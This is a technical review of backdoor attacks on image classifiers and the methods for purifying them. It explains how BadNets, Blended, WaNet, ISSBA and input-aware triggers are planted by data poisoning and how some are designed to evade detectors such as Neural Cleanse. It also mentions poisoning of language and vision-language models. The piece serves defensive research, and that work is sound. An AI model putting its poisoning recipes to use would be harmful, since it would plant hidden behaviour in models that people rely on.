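# Do backdoor defences for image classifiers work on larger models and against input-dependent triggers?

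## What is a backdoor, and what does it mean to remove one after training?

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a machine-learning model by tampering with its training or by editing its weights afterwards. The behaviour appears only when an input contains a signal chosen by the attacker, called the trigger. For example, a backdoored road-sign classifier labels ordinary signs about as accurately as one without a backdoor, but gives the attacker's chosen label when a sign has a particular sticker on it. The first backdoor attacks on neural networks appeared in 2017, and the first countermeasures appeared a year later.

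Researchers have since published many backdoor defences, but have tested them on a rather narrow range of datasets. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 183 papers. Nearly 60% of the defences act on a model after its training. Over 73% were tested on MNIST (handwritten digits) or CIFAR-10 (32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes), while only about 20% of the papers used ImageNet-1K, a much harder dataset with a thousand classes. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, reports that researchers designed most mitigations for image classifiers built on convolutional networks, which slide small filters over a picture, and for triggers with a fixed pattern.

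A static trigger is the same for every input, such as the same sticker placed on any sign. An input-dependent trigger (also called dynamic, input-aware or sample-specific) is computed from the input, so each image gets its own.

It is still unclear whether methods that researchers built on small convolutional classifiers also work on larger models and other kinds of model, and whether they work against triggers stronger than the fixed patch.

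### How poisoning plants a backdoor

Most attackers in this literature work through the training data. A trigger function T turns an input x, such as a photograph, into its triggered version T(x). The attacker picks a target class t, the label they want the model to give triggered inputs. They alter M of the N training examples, and M/N is the poisoning rate. In a dirty-label attack, the attacker also changes the labels of those examples, usually to t. In a clean-label attack, the labels stay correct. According to NIST, clean-label attacks typically need more poisoned examples but make a more realistic assumption about what an attacker controls.

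In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) used one of the simplest possible trigger functions, in which T(x) overwrites a few pixels in a fixed place. For their first experiment, they copied a random share of the MNIST training images, put one bright pixel or a small pattern of them in the bottom right corner of each copy, gave the copies the label they wanted, and added them to the training set. They then trained a standard small network on the mixture, adjusting the step size and batch size in some runs to make training converge. To lower its error on the poisoned copies, the network must learn to link the bright corner to the new label, because the rest of the image still matches the original label.

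They repeated this for all 90 pairs of a true digit and a wrong target digit. The error on clean images was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than that of a network without the backdoor, and at most 0.09% of triggered images failed to get the attacker's label. Ordinary testing misses the attack because a buyer's held-out images don't contain the trigger, and on those images the backdoored network is almost as accurate as a clean one.

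A second experiment used photographs of US road signs, with a sticker the size of a Post-it note as the trigger. Each of the three stickers tested made the backdoored detector label over 90% of stop signs as speed-limit signs. Average accuracy on clean images stayed within three percentage points of the 90.0% achieved by a detector without a backdoor. The researchers also photographed a stop sign near their office with a real yellow Post-it stuck on it, and the detector labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

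Further training can weaken a backdoor without removing it. Gu and colleagues took a backdoored network trained on US signs, kept its convolutional layers, and retrained its final layers from scratch on clean images of Swedish signs. The new network scored 74.9% on clean Swedish signs and 61.6% on triggered ones, whereas the same trigger lowered the accuracy of a network without a backdoor by only 2.5 points. The backdoor now caused a general loss of accuracy on triggered signs. The convolutional layers, which were not retrained, contained groups of neurons that activated only when the trigger was present.

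The other basic case gives the attacker less to work with. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, assumed an attacker who knows neither the model nor the training data and can only slip in a few examples. Their Blended attack lays a faint image k over the whole picture:

T(x) = αk + (1 − α)x

The blend ratio α, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly the overlay shows. When k is random noise and α is 0.2, the overlay is hard for a person to notice. The attacker can poison the training data with a faint overlay and later use a stronger one to trigger the backdoor. Chen and colleagues added 115 poisoned images, with α at 0.2, to a dataset of about 600,000 face images of 1,283 people. When they applied the overlay at 0.5, the system classified 97.43% of the triggered faces as the target person. Its accuracy on clean faces was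 97.82%, compared with 97.83% for a system trained without poisoned images.

The poisoning rate there is about 0.02%. It can be this low partly because the dataset has many classes. Each person has fewer than 500 images on average, so 115 extra images under one name make up a sizeable part of that class.

Later evaluations often poison a far larger share of the training data. *Revisiting the Auxiliary Data in Backdoor Purification* (2025) uses 10% by default, and *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark with 20 attacks and 32 defences, tests rates from 0.1% to 10%. Most defences in *BackdoorBench* easily defeat BadNets, but most fail against Blended on all four datasets. Success against a fixed patch is therefore weak evidence that a defence will work even against another static trigger.

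### What the two standard numbers measure

Clean accuracy (CA) is the share of untriggered inputs that the model gets right. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants. Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, write both as probabilities over a test set, where f is the model and y the true label:

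CA = Pr[f(x) = y]

ASR = Pr[f(T(x)) = t]

The second count has to exclude test images that already belong to class t, because a model without a backdoor would also classify them as t.

CIFAR-10's test set has 10,000 images in ten equal classes, so the ASR is measured on the 9,000 images outside the target class. Suppose the trigger makes the model assign 8,820 of those to the target class, for an ASR of 98%. After purification, the same trigger succeeds on 270, and the ASR falls by 95 points to 3%. Suppose also that the model classifies 9,150 of the full 10,000 images correctly without the trigger before purification, and 8,980 after it. CA then falls by 1.7 points, from 91.5% to 89.8%.

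That 3% is best compared with a baseline slightly above zero. The repaired model still gets about one clean image in ten wrong, and if its mistakes were spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, it would classify roughly 1% of the non-target images as t even without a backdoor.

Wu and colleagues combine the two changes into a single score, the defence effectiveness rate. To calculate it, they set any negative drop to zero, subtract the drop in CA from the drop in ASR, add one and halve the result. In the example, the score is (0.95 − 0.017 + 1)/2, or about 0.97. A defence that changes nothing scores 0.5, so a published value of 0.6 or 0.7 is less impressive than it may look.

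They also report robust accuracy, the share of triggered images that the model assigns to their true class. The ASR doesn't measure this, since the 8,550 images in the example that no longer go to t may have gone to another wrong class. A low ASR straight after the repair also doesn't prove that the backdoor is gone, so *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (2024) measures the ASR again after a further attack on the purified model.

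### What the defender has to work with

Someone who downloads a trained model, or pays another firm to train one, has the weights and can change them. The usual threat model for purification also assumes that the defender has a clean-data budget, a small amount of data trusted to be free of poison. BackdoorBench gives defences based on fine-tuning (a short round of further training) 5% of the training set, or 2,500 images for CIFAR-10.

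That is a fairly generous assumption, more because of where the data comes from than how much of it there is. Clean examples from the model's own training dataset are about the best a defender could hope for, and *Revisiting the Auxiliary Data in Backdoor Purification* treats them as a way to find the upper bound of what purification achieves. A defender who has only a downloaded model may have to collect images elsewhere.

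The defender does not know the trigger. If they did, they could repair the model much more directly by adding the trigger to clean images, keeping the correct labels, and fine-tuning until the model stops responding to it. *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* includes this idealised case, which it calls exact purification. In practice, defenders have to reconstruct an approximation of the trigger from the model's behaviour, or try to disrupt the backdoor without knowing the trigger.

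Training a new model may be a reasonable alternative to removing a backdoor from a ten-class classifier of thumbnails. For a large model, the first obstacle is the amount of computation required. Gu and colleagues pointed out in 2017 that training could take weeks on many processors, which was why people outsourced it or started from somebody else's weights. A user with the resources to retrain would often have had no need for the untrusted model.

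The second obstacle is the data. A person who downloads a model often has no copy of its training set, and anyone who does have one would be retraining on the same poison. They could filter the poison out first, but this is harder in larger datasets. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters on 6 to 260 billion tokens (word fragments). They found that an attacker needs nearly the same number of poisoned documents whatever the size of the dataset. The same number of documents makes up a share of the largest dataset more than forty times smaller than its share of the smallest.

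Model purification, or simply purification, repairs a trained model by changing its weights so that the trigger loses its effect but the model keeps its ordinary performance. A training-time defence instead tries to learn a clean model from a poisoned dataset, so the defender must control the training run. Detection flags a suspect dataset, model or incoming input, but does not repair anything by itself.

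Input purification cleans each input before the model sees it and leaves the backdoor in the model. *SemPurify* (2026), for example, removes the trigger using a large text-to-image model guided by tags and other information about the picture's content. On one Nvidia A100 processor, this takes 0.51 seconds per 256 by 256 pixel image, compared with 15.3 seconds for DataElixir, an earlier method. The operator has to run input purification on every query, whereas model purification is done once, but input purification suits an operator who cannot modify the weights.

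A defender often cannot be sure that a model has a backdoor, and better detection may not always help. A 2022 result showed that an adversary can plant a backdoor so that no efficient test can tell the model from an honestly trained one. Starting from that result, *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) shows that a defender can sometimes remove a backdoor without being able to detect it. One of its procedures provably removes every backdoor, assuming the true labels lie close to a "Fourier-heavy" function (roughly, one in which a few wave-like components carry much of the weight). That assumption is strong, and the proof does not cover any of the practical methods for image classifiers.

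A defender who purifies models as a precaution will sometimes purify one that has no backdoor, so the method should not harm clean models. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) tests its method, OrthoPurify, on two clean models that handle images and text together. Three of the four scores rose after purification. The fourth, for LLaVA-1.5-7B on questions about images, fell from 71.03 to 66.93. The paper describes the degradation of clean models as negligible, which is hard to reconcile with a loss of four points when there was no backdoor to remove.

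*Plato's Form* (2026) sets the same requirement for language models. Its method builds prototypes of backdoor changes from pairs of clean and backdoored models, then suppresses only the part of a submitted model's weights that aligns with them. A clean model should have little to suppress. Such checks are still uncommon, and Abad and colleagues list behaviour under benign conditions among the things defence papers report too rarely.

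## How do the standard purification methods for image classifiers work?

A defender who does not know the trigger can train the model further on clean images, which may remove the backdoor. They can also find and remove the parts of the network that carry the backdoor, or search for an input change that acts like the trigger and train the model to classify images correctly when that change is present. The nine methods below cover all three approaches. Apart from plain fine-tuning, they date from 2018 to 2023, and researchers still use them as baselines for newer methods.

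### Further training on clean images

Fine-tuning is the simplest method. The defender has a small clean dataset D and continues to train the model on it. If θ stands for the model's weights, and ℓ for a loss that grows as the prediction gets further from the correct label, fine-tuning looks for weights that minimise

L(θ) = average over (x, y) in D of ℓ(f(x; θ), y)

This formula does not include the trigger, so fine-tuning removes a backdoor only as a side effect, if the weights change enough while the model learns to fit D a little better. The weights may hardly change, because in most experiments D comes from the model's own training data, where the loss is already close to zero.

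Wu and colleagues found some evidence of this when they fine-tuned CIFAR-10 models with a clean-label backdoor. At a poisoning rate of 5%, the backdoored model classified 99% of the fine-tuning images correctly before fine-tuning, which then barely changed how its neurons responded to triggered images. At 10%, the model initially classified only 92% of those images correctly, and fine-tuning changed the neurons' responses much more. The backdoor was also easier to remove at the higher rate. Across attacks, the ASR after fine-tuning tends to rise with the poisoning rate and then fall sharply.

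FT-SAM, which Zhu and colleagues introduced in 2023, makes the weights move further. It replaces the ordinary objective with one from sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), a training technique that looks for weights whose loss stays low even after a small disturbance:

min over θ of [ max over ε, with ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ, of L(θ + ε) ]

At each step, the algorithm first finds the small change ε to the weights that raises the loss most. It then computes the gradient (the direction in which the loss rises fastest) at the changed weights and uses it to update the original ones. FT-SAM scales ε so that larger weights change more. Its designers had noticed that neurons involved in a backdoor often have unusually large weights, and that this kind of training shrinks them. Each step needs two passes through the network, and *Augmented Neural Fine-Tuning for Efficient Backdoor Purification* (Karim, Al Arafat and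 colleagues, 2024) describes the resulting increase in running time as notable.

Neural Attention Distillation (NAD), from Li and colleagues in 2021, uses fine-tuning to produce a teacher. The defender fine-tunes a copy of the backdoored model on D and freezes it. The original model, now the student, then trains on D with an extra penalty for attending to different places from the teacher. To measure this, NAD takes the activations at a given layer, squares them and adds them up across channels. (A channel is the output of one filter, a map of where in the picture that filter responded.) The sum is a single map of where the layer responds most strongly. With a(T) and a(S) as the teacher's and student's maps at a layer, each scaled to length one, the student minimises

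L(θ) + β × sum over layers of ‖a(T) − a(S)‖

Copying the teacher's attention might help because a backdoored model should respond strongly to the trigger's location, and the teacher somewhat less so. But the defender has no triggered images, so the student copies the teacher only on clean ones. The teacher is also made by ordinary fine-tuning, and if that has left the backdoor largely intact, the student may have nothing better to copy. The results also depend heavily on β. Wu and colleagues found that a large β badly damages clean accuracy, while a small one fails to bring down the ASR of Blended, the faint-overlay attack.

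### Cutting out channels

Pruning methods are based on the idea that a limited set of channels carries the backdoor. *Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual approach, which multiplies each channel's output by a mask value between 0 and 1. A value of 0 removes the channel. The idea has some empirical support. For example, Gu and colleagues found neurons in their road-sign network that activated only when the trigger was present.

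Fine-Pruning, published by Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg in 2018, looks for exactly such neurons:

1. Run clean images through the model and record the average activation of each channel in the last convolutional layer.
2. Remove channels one at a time, starting with the least active, until accuracy on clean images falls below a chosen limit.
3. Fine-tune what remains on the clean data.

The reasoning behind the first two steps is that a channel that is inactive on clean images is either useless or reserved for the trigger. The last step, fine-tuning, is included because an attacker who expects pruning can make the backdoor use channels that clean images also need. Pruning then leaves the backdoor in place, so removing it depends entirely on fine-tuning.

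Adversarial Neuron Pruning (ANP) looks for fragile neurons instead of dormant ones. Dongxian Wu and Yisen Wang, who introduced it in 2021, observed that if they disturbed the neurons of a backdoored network slightly, it began to put clean images in the target class, even though no trigger was present. The neurons responsible for this were mostly the ones that the backdoor used. ANP therefore learns a mask m over the neurons, whose weights are w and biases b, by solving

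min over m of [ α L(m ⊙ w, b) + (1 − α) × max over δ, ξ of L((m + δ) ⊙ w, (1 + ξ) ⊙ b) ]

Here ⊙ means that each neuron's weights or bias are multiplied by that neuron's own number. The first term keeps the masked network accurate on clean images. The second is the largest loss that can result from changing every neuron's weights by δ and its bias by ξ, both within a small limit. The mask can reduce this loss by scaling down the neurons that contribute most to it. The constant α sets the balance between accuracy and robustness. After optimising the mask, the defender removes every neuron whose mask value is below a threshold.

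ANP leaves the weights it doesn't remove unchanged, so it has relatively few numbers to learn. The paper that introduced it reported good results with only 1% of CIFAR-10's training images. In practice, ANP applies the masks and disturbances to the network's batch normalisation layers, which rescale each channel's activations using averages collected during training. Networks without these layers need a modified version.

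Channel Lipschitz Pruning (CLP), from Zheng and colleagues in 2022, needs no images at all. A small trigger has to make a large difference to the output, so at least some channels should be unusually sensitive to changes in their input. CLP estimates each channel's sensitivity from its weights alone, as an upper limit on how much its output can change when its input changes by one unit. This limit is the largest singular value of the channel's weight matrix, adjusted for the scaling in batch normalisation. Let σ(k) be the value for channel k, and let μ and s be the mean and standard deviation of these values in the same layer. CLP then removes channel k if

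σ(k) > μ + u × s

where u is a threshold set by the defender, typically around 3. The whole procedure takes one calculation per channel. Its weakness is that it can only find outliers. If a backdoor is spread over many channels, none of them may stand out. Wu and colleagues suggest this as the reason why CLP, unlike fine-tuning, mostly does worse as the poisoning rate rises.

The thresholds for both ANP and CLP are hard to choose in practice, because small changes in them greatly affect both the ASR and clean accuracy. A defender can measure clean accuracy while choosing a threshold, but has no triggered images for measuring the ASR.

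### Reconstructing the trigger

Exact purification needs the real trigger. Neural Cleanse, which Wang and colleagues introduced in 2019, looks for a substitute by trigger inversion, a search for an input change that has the same effect. It uses a mask m, which says how much of each pixel to overwrite, and a pattern Δ, which says what to write there. The altered image is

x′ = (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ Δ

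For each class t in turn, Neural Cleanse solves

min over m, Δ of [ average over x in D of ℓ(f(x′), t) + λ × (sum of the entries of m) ]

The first term pushes the search towards a change that makes the model assign every image to class t, and the second keeps that change small. Overwriting enough of an image can move it into any class, so the search finds a change that works for every t. But if t is the target class of a BadNets-style backdoor, a few pixels should be enough, and the mask for t should be much smaller than the others. Neural Cleanse measures how far each mask's size is from the median and flags unusually small masks. If it flags a class, the defender fine-tunes the model on correctly labelled images, some of which carry the reconstructed trigger.

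The repair therefore depends on detection, and if the search flags nothing, the backdoor stays. The objective also assumes that one mask and one pattern work for all images, that the mask is small, and that the defender can go through the target classes one by one.

I-BAU, or implicit backdoor adversarial unlearning, drops the mask and the search over classes. Zeng and colleagues published it in 2022. They look for one perturbation δ that causes as many errors as possible when added to every clean image, and train the model to withstand it:

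min over θ of [ max over δ, with ‖δ‖ ≤ C, of average over (x, y) in D of ℓ(f(x + δ; θ), y) ]

The simplest way to solve this is to alternate between finding the worst δ for the current weights and training against it. But the worst δ shifts as the weights are updated. I-BAU adds a term to the gradient to account for this shift, and approximates the term through repeated small calculations because computing it exactly would take far too much computation for a neural network. The limit C on the size of δ replaces Neural Cleanse's preference for small masks, so the trigger can cover the whole picture if it is faint enough, but a single δ must still work for all images.

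Shared Adversarial Unlearning (SAU), published by Wei and colleagues in 2023, finds a separate perturbation for each image. Small, carefully chosen perturbations can fool almost any image classifier, with or without a backdoor, so training against all of them lowers clean accuracy to fix weaknesses unrelated to the backdoor. SAU narrows the search by keeping a frozen copy of the backdoored model. For each clean image, it looks for a bounded perturbation that makes the frozen copy and the model under repair choose the same wrong class. It then updates the model under repair so that it still classifies clean images correctly but no longer makes the same mistakes as the frozen copy on the perturbed ones.

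A trigger that still works after the repair must send an image to the target class in both the original and the repaired model, so it is a shared mistake. If the search covers all such mistakes within the size limit, training against them also removes the backdoor. The update doesn't require the repaired model to give the right answer, so the model may give a different wrong one, which counts as a success when measured by the ASR but not by robust accuracy.

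### What each method assumes

The table compares the methods' assumptions. "None stated" means that the method's objective does not describe the trigger, though the method may still fail on some triggers. The compute column compares each method's compute with that of fine-tuning on the same data.

| Method | Assumption about the trigger | Assumption about the network | Clean data | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
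| Fine-tuning | None stated; the backdoor must fade under clean training | None beyond trainable weights | Small labelled set | Baseline |
| FT-SAM | None stated | Backdoor neurons have large weights | Small labelled set | About twice the passes per step |
| NAD | It changes where the network attends | Layers whose activations form spatial maps | Small labelled set | Fine-tuning for the teacher, then training of the student |
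| Fine-Pruning | It activates channels that clean images leave dormant | Separable channels, with the backdoor visible in the last convolutional layer | Small labelled set | A ranking pass and repeated accuracy checks, then fine-tuning |
| ANP | None stated | Backdoor neurons are fragile; batch normalisation in the standard version | Small labelled set, 1% in the original work | An adversarial search at each mask update |
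| CLP | A small change with a large effect on some channels | Channels that can be compared within a layer; few of them carry the backdoor | None | One matrix calculation per channel, no training |
| Neural Cleanse | One small pattern in a fixed place works for all images | A list of classes short enough to search one by one | Small set, with labels for the repair | One search per class, then fine-tuning |
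| I-BAU | One bounded, additive change works for all images | Gradients with respect to the input | Small labelled set | A search for δ and an extra gradient term in each round |
| SAU | A bounded, additive change, which may differ between images | Gradients with respect to the input; a fixed set of classes | Small labelled set | A search for every image in each batch, using two models |

Fine-tuning tends to overfit when it uses much less than BackdoorBench's 5% of the training data, because the model memorises the few images and gets worse on others. Dunnett and colleagues report that fine-tuning methods have generally beaten pruning methods but lose more performance when clean data is scarce.

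Newer methods often combine ideas from different rows. Dunnett and colleagues search for perturbations as SAU does, but prune channels instead of adjusting weights. They learn a mask that should remove the backdoor and keep the ordinary task, together with a kind of inverse that should do the opposite. Building perturbations with the inverse-masked network pushes the search towards the backdoor and away from ordinary adversarial weaknesses. Most channels serve both tasks, so the method also learns which ones to leave alone. Otherwise, the mask and its inverse would have to divide all the channels between them.

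Karim and colleagues try to avoid the adversarial search. They train a mask on mixtures of clean images, λx₁ + (1 − λ)x₂, with the two labels mixed in the same proportion. They prove that, for a simplified network with two classes, the loss on these mixtures is at least as large as the loss on correctly labelled images with the real trigger. Reducing the loss on the mixtures would then also reduce the loss on the triggered images, although the defender never sees the trigger. The proof requires the trigger to be smaller than a certain bound, so the guarantee still depends on the trigger's size even though the method doesn't try to reconstruct the trigger. They claim that the method can work with a single clean image per class.

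### Results on BadNets and Blended

BackdoorBench's main comparison tests 12 attacks against 16 defences at five poisoning rates, on four datasets and four network designs. Its standard case is CIFAR-10 with PreAct-ResNet18, an 18-layer convolutional network that reaches 93.65% accuracy when trained on unpoisoned data. Some of the people who built BackdoorBench also helped design FT-SAM and SAU, though the code and trained models are public.

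Wu and colleagues' overview uses a poisoning rate of 5%. On that network, most defences lower the attack success rate without a large loss of clean accuracy, although most of them fail against the Blended attack. Recovering the right label also gets harder as the number of classes grows. In the charts that plot robust accuracy against attack success rate, the shortfall in robust accuracy is smallest for CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, and largest for Tiny ImageNet, which has 200.

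*TARE* (Xu, Xu and Zhu, 2026) repeated part of the benchmark at 10% poisoning, with several training runs for each attack. A repair counted as successful if it left an ASR of 5% or less. Fine-tuning, NAD, Fine-Pruning, ANP, I-BAU and SAU each succeeded in all 11 runs against BadNets, and Neural Cleanse succeeded in 8. Fine-tuning left an average ASR of about 1.5%.

They then tried fine-tuning, Fine-Pruning and NAD against Blended and three other attacks that BackdoorBench classes as using the same trigger function for every image. Only one of the 69 attempts succeeded. ANP, I-BAU and SAU did better on Blended, succeeding in at least half of the runs. However, the benchmark's procedure chooses ANP's pruning threshold using the ASR on test images, which no real defender could do.

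So fine-tuning on clean data, the most common repair in practice, almost always removes a fixed patch but almost never removes a fixed overlay. Even the success against the patch depends on the set-up. In their own version of the experiment, Xu and colleagues used a closely related network, 5% poisoning and the same fine-tuning settings as BackdoorBench. They got the ASR down to 5% in only one of eight runs, and the average ASR was 37%. Wu and colleagues' findings suggest that the lower poisoning rate may be part of the reason, but the two set-ups also differ in other ways.

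Whether purification works also depends on how the attacker trained the model. BackdoorBench normally lowers the learning rate, the size of each training step, gradually towards zero. Fine-tuning, Fine-Pruning and NAD succeeded in all 33 attempts on BadNets models trained this way, but in 15 of 33 when Xu and colleagues kept the learning rate constant. A defender who downloads a model usually can't control the schedule and may not know which one the attacker used.

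Neural Cleanse also flags models that have no working backdoor. Xu and colleagues ran it on 11 models trained with the BadNets procedure but with no more than ten poisoned images, too few to plant a working backdoor. It flagged 5 of them, and the resulting repairs lowered their clean accuracy by an average of 2.7 points. Most of the other methods also lower the accuracy of a model that has no backdoor.

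### When the clean data comes from somewhere else

*Revisiting the Auxiliary Data in Backdoor Purification* tests how much depends on having clean images from the model's own training set, using the BackdoorBench code, 10% poisoning and always the same amount of clean data, equal to 5% of the training set. The researchers compared five sources:

- images that the model saw in training, with perfect knowledge of which ones were clean;
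- images from the same dataset that they had held back from training;
- images with altered brightness, a change that did not occur in training;
- synthetic images from generative models;
- for CIFAR-10, photographs of the same ten classes taken from ImageNet and shrunk to size.

The table below gives their results for BadNets on CIFAR-10, with PreAct-ResNet18. Each cell shows clean accuracy after purification, followed by the ASR, both in per cent.

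| Method | Held-back images | Altered brightness | Synthetic | ImageNet photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 88.72 / 1.90 | 88.23 / 1.57 | 86.19 / 3.23 | 76.42 / 1.67 |
| FT-SAM | 90.20 / 1.22 | 89.72 / 1.58 | 87.82 / 0.83 | 79.66 / 0.80 |
| ANP | 89.03 / 1.28 | 86.91 / 0.28 | 88.44 / 0.46 | 82.74 / 0.00 |
| SAU | 86.79 / 0.68 | 87.58 / 1.73 | 88.50 / 0.42 | 79.87 / 0.78 |

The methods remove the backdoor in every case, but replacing held-back CIFAR-10 images with other data can lower clean accuracy. With ImageNet photographs, accuracy is 12.3 points lower for fine-tuning, 10.5 for FT-SAM and 6.3 for ANP. ANP's smaller loss fits its design, since it can remove neurons but cannot retrain the rest of the network to suit the new pictures. Synthetic images reduce accuracy much less, and SAU's accuracy is slightly higher with them. These results cover only ten broad classes, though,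 and image generators have been trained on many pictures of things like aeroplanes and dogs.

Synthetic data does worse on harder tasks. When FT-SAM was run with synthetic images on Tiny ImageNet, the repaired BadNets model classified only 15.39% of clean images correctly. PreAct-ResNet18 normally reaches about 58% on that dataset in BackdoorBench. The ASR was only 0.04%, but the model was no longer accurate enough to be of much use.

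Images that the model did not see in training are sometimes better for removing a backdoor than images it did see. The training images consistently preserve the most clean accuracy, but plain fine-tuning struggles to remove Blended with them and does better with unseen images. The researchers attribute this to unseen images pushing the weights further from where the attacker left them. Wu and colleagues similarly found, when they varied the poisoning rate, that fine-tuning worked better when the model did not already fit the clean images. But for backdoors that training images already remove well, unseen images sometimes lower the ASR further and sometimes raise it.

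This complicates the paper's description of familiar images as a way to find the upper bound of purification. Familiar images seem to give an upper bound on the accuracy a model keeps, but not on how thoroughly it loses the backdoor. Unfamiliar data might therefore help a defender, if there were a way to limit the damage to clean accuracy.

The paper proposes one, called Guided Input Calibration. Before purification, it adjusts each of the defender's images slightly so that the backdoored model classifies it correctly with more confidence:

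min over g of [ sum over (x, y) of ℓ(f(g(x)), y) ], with g(x) close to x

In the experiments, g adds a separate small perturbation to each image while the model's weights stay fixed. The defender then purifies the model on the adjusted images with one of the usual methods. With ImageNet photographs and BadNets, calibration raises clean accuracy from 76.42% to 85.06% for fine-tuning and from 79.66% to 86.99% for FT-SAM. On Tiny ImageNet with synthetic images, it raises the FT-SAM result from 15.39% to 39.62%, which is still far below normal.

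Using a backdoored model to adjust clean images carries some risk, because the adjustment could reproduce the trigger. The researchers therefore limit the size of the perturbations, and they report that the adjusted images did not resemble poisoned ones. Calibration also makes unfamiliar data more familiar to the model, and the unfamiliarity seemed to help against Blended. For FT-SAM with ImageNet photographs, the ASR of Blended was 10.07% without calibration and 10.47% with it, so calibration did little harm, but about one in ten triggered images was still classified as the target class.

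## How do input-dependent triggers work, and which assumptions do they break?

BadNets and Blended both add the same pattern to every image, so a defender who reconstructs it once has it for all of them. In 2020 and 2021, researchers published several attacks without this weakness, of which Input-Aware Dynamic, WaNet, ISSBA and LIRA have become common test cases for defences.

The four attacks vary the trigger in different ways, although papers often group them together. WaNet applies the same transformation to every image, and only the resulting pixel changes differ. The other three compute a new pattern for each image, although a pattern made for one image may still work on others. These differences affect which defences each attack can get past.

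### Input-Aware Dynamic: a pattern that works on one image only

Nguyen and Tran (2020), in *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack*, assume an attacker who controls the whole training run. The attacker trains a generator g alongside the classifier. For each image x, the generator produces a mask m(x) and a pattern p(x), and the triggered image is

T(x) = (1 − m(x)) ⊙ x + m(x) ⊙ p(x)

Neural Cleanse uses the same formula for its reconstructed trigger, except that its mask and pattern do not depend on x.

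Without further constraints, the generator would settle on one pattern for all images. The attacker prevents this partly with a diversity loss, computed on pairs of images x and x′:

‖x − x′‖ / ‖g(x) − g(x′)‖

The attacker's training loss includes a term that is large when two different images get similar patterns. The attacker also uses cross-trigger training, which puts the pattern made for one image on a second image and keeps the second image's correct label. In the experiments, about 10% of training images carry their own pattern and the target label, and another 10% are cross-trigger images. To fit both groups, the classifier has to distinguish an image's own pattern from one made for another image.

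On CIFAR-10, the attack success rate was 99.32%. The classifier correctly labelled 94.65% of clean test images and still labelled 88.16% correctly when they carried patterns made for other images. On GTSRB, a dataset of German road signs, it correctly labelled 96.80% of images with mismatched patterns.

Nguyen and Tran also trained versions with parts of the method removed. Without cross-trigger training, accuracy on mismatched images fell to about 10%, because a pattern made for one image now triggered the backdoor on others. The diversity loss still made the patterns look different, but the classifier had evidently learned something they had in common. Neural Cleanse easily detected this version. Without the diversity loss, the generator gave every image the same pattern, so the classifier saw identical triggered images with contradictory labels and never learned the task.

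### WaNet: one warp for all images

Nguyen and Tran (2021), in *WaNet*, bend the image slightly instead of adding anything to it. The attacker chooses random shifts for a 4 by 4 grid of control points, scales them to a small average size, and interpolates between them so that every pixel has a shift. These shifts make up the warping field M. The triggered image is

T(x) = W(x, M)

where W takes the colour of each pixel from a nearby point in the original, at the offset that M gives. If that point lies between pixels, W averages the surrounding ones.

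The attacker chooses M once and uses it for every image, but the residual (the difference between the triggered image and the original) still varies. The warp changes almost nothing in clear sky, where neighbouring pixels have nearly the same colour, but it changes a lot along the edge of a road sign. Because M is the same for every image, WaNet is closer to a static trigger than its varying residuals make it appear.

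When Nguyen and Tran trained a classifier on only clean and warped images, it learned pixel-level traces of the warping process instead of the warp itself. The backdoor worked, but Neural Cleanse could reproduce its effect with a few scattered points and flagged the model. Nguyen and Tran therefore added a "noise mode". About 10% of training images got the warp M and the target label, while another 20% got M with random offsets and kept their correct label, so the classifier had to learn M specifically. On CIFAR-10, the final model had an attack success rate of 99.55% and correctly classified 93.55% of images with a randomly altered warp.

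The warp is also hard to see. Forty people who had learned how the attack works tried to tell 25 genuine road-sign images from 25 triggered ones. They mistook 38.6% of WaNet's triggered images for genuine ones, compared with 8.7% for a patch and 1.4% for Blended. The trigger can also still work after an image is photographed. When Nguyen and Tran displayed 50 triggered images on a screen and photographed them with a phone, the ASR was 96%.

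### ISSBA: a hidden message in each image

*Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2020) introduced ISSBA, also called SSBA. The attack uses a technique from steganography, which hides information in other data. The attacker trains an encoder network to hide a short string, such as the name of the target class, in an image. A decoder network is trained alongside it to recover the string. Training penalises visible changes to the image and errors in the recovered string. The attacker then uses the encoder to make the poisoned images. The string is the same each time, but the encoder hides it differently in each image, so the residual varies.

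The attacker needs much less access than for the other three attacks, because they only have to poison some of the training data. The victim can then train a classifier in the ordinary way. When Li and colleagues poisoned 10% of a training set covering 200 ImageNet classes, the ASR was 99.5% and clean accuracy was 85.5%, compared with 85.8% without poisoning. Poisoning 2% still gave an ASR above 95%.

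Calling these triggers "invisible" is a slight overstatement. The triggered images still look natural, but the largest change to any single colour value in these images was about 83 on a scale from 0 to 255.

ISSBA has no equivalent of cross-trigger training, so nothing in its design stops one image's residual from activating the backdoor on another. Li and colleagues tested this by adding one test image's residual to another. The ASR fell to 23.3% on ImageNet, but was still 98.1% on a dataset of celebrity faces. They suggest that faces are similar enough for the trigger to carry over. The encoder could also add working triggers to images of random noise, with an ASR of 99.9% or more. The classifier has probably learned, at least in part, to recognise a mark that the encoder leaves on every image, which would make the trigger less specific to each image than its varying residual suggests.

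### LIRA: trigger and classifier learned together

Doan, Lao and colleagues (2021), in *LIRA*, add faint noise from a generator g:

T(x) = x + g(x), with no pixel changed by more than ε

The attacker looks for a classifier f that does well on clean images and is as vulnerable as possible to the generator trained against it:

min over f of average [ ½ ℓ(f(x), y) + ½ ℓ(f(T\*(x)), t) ]

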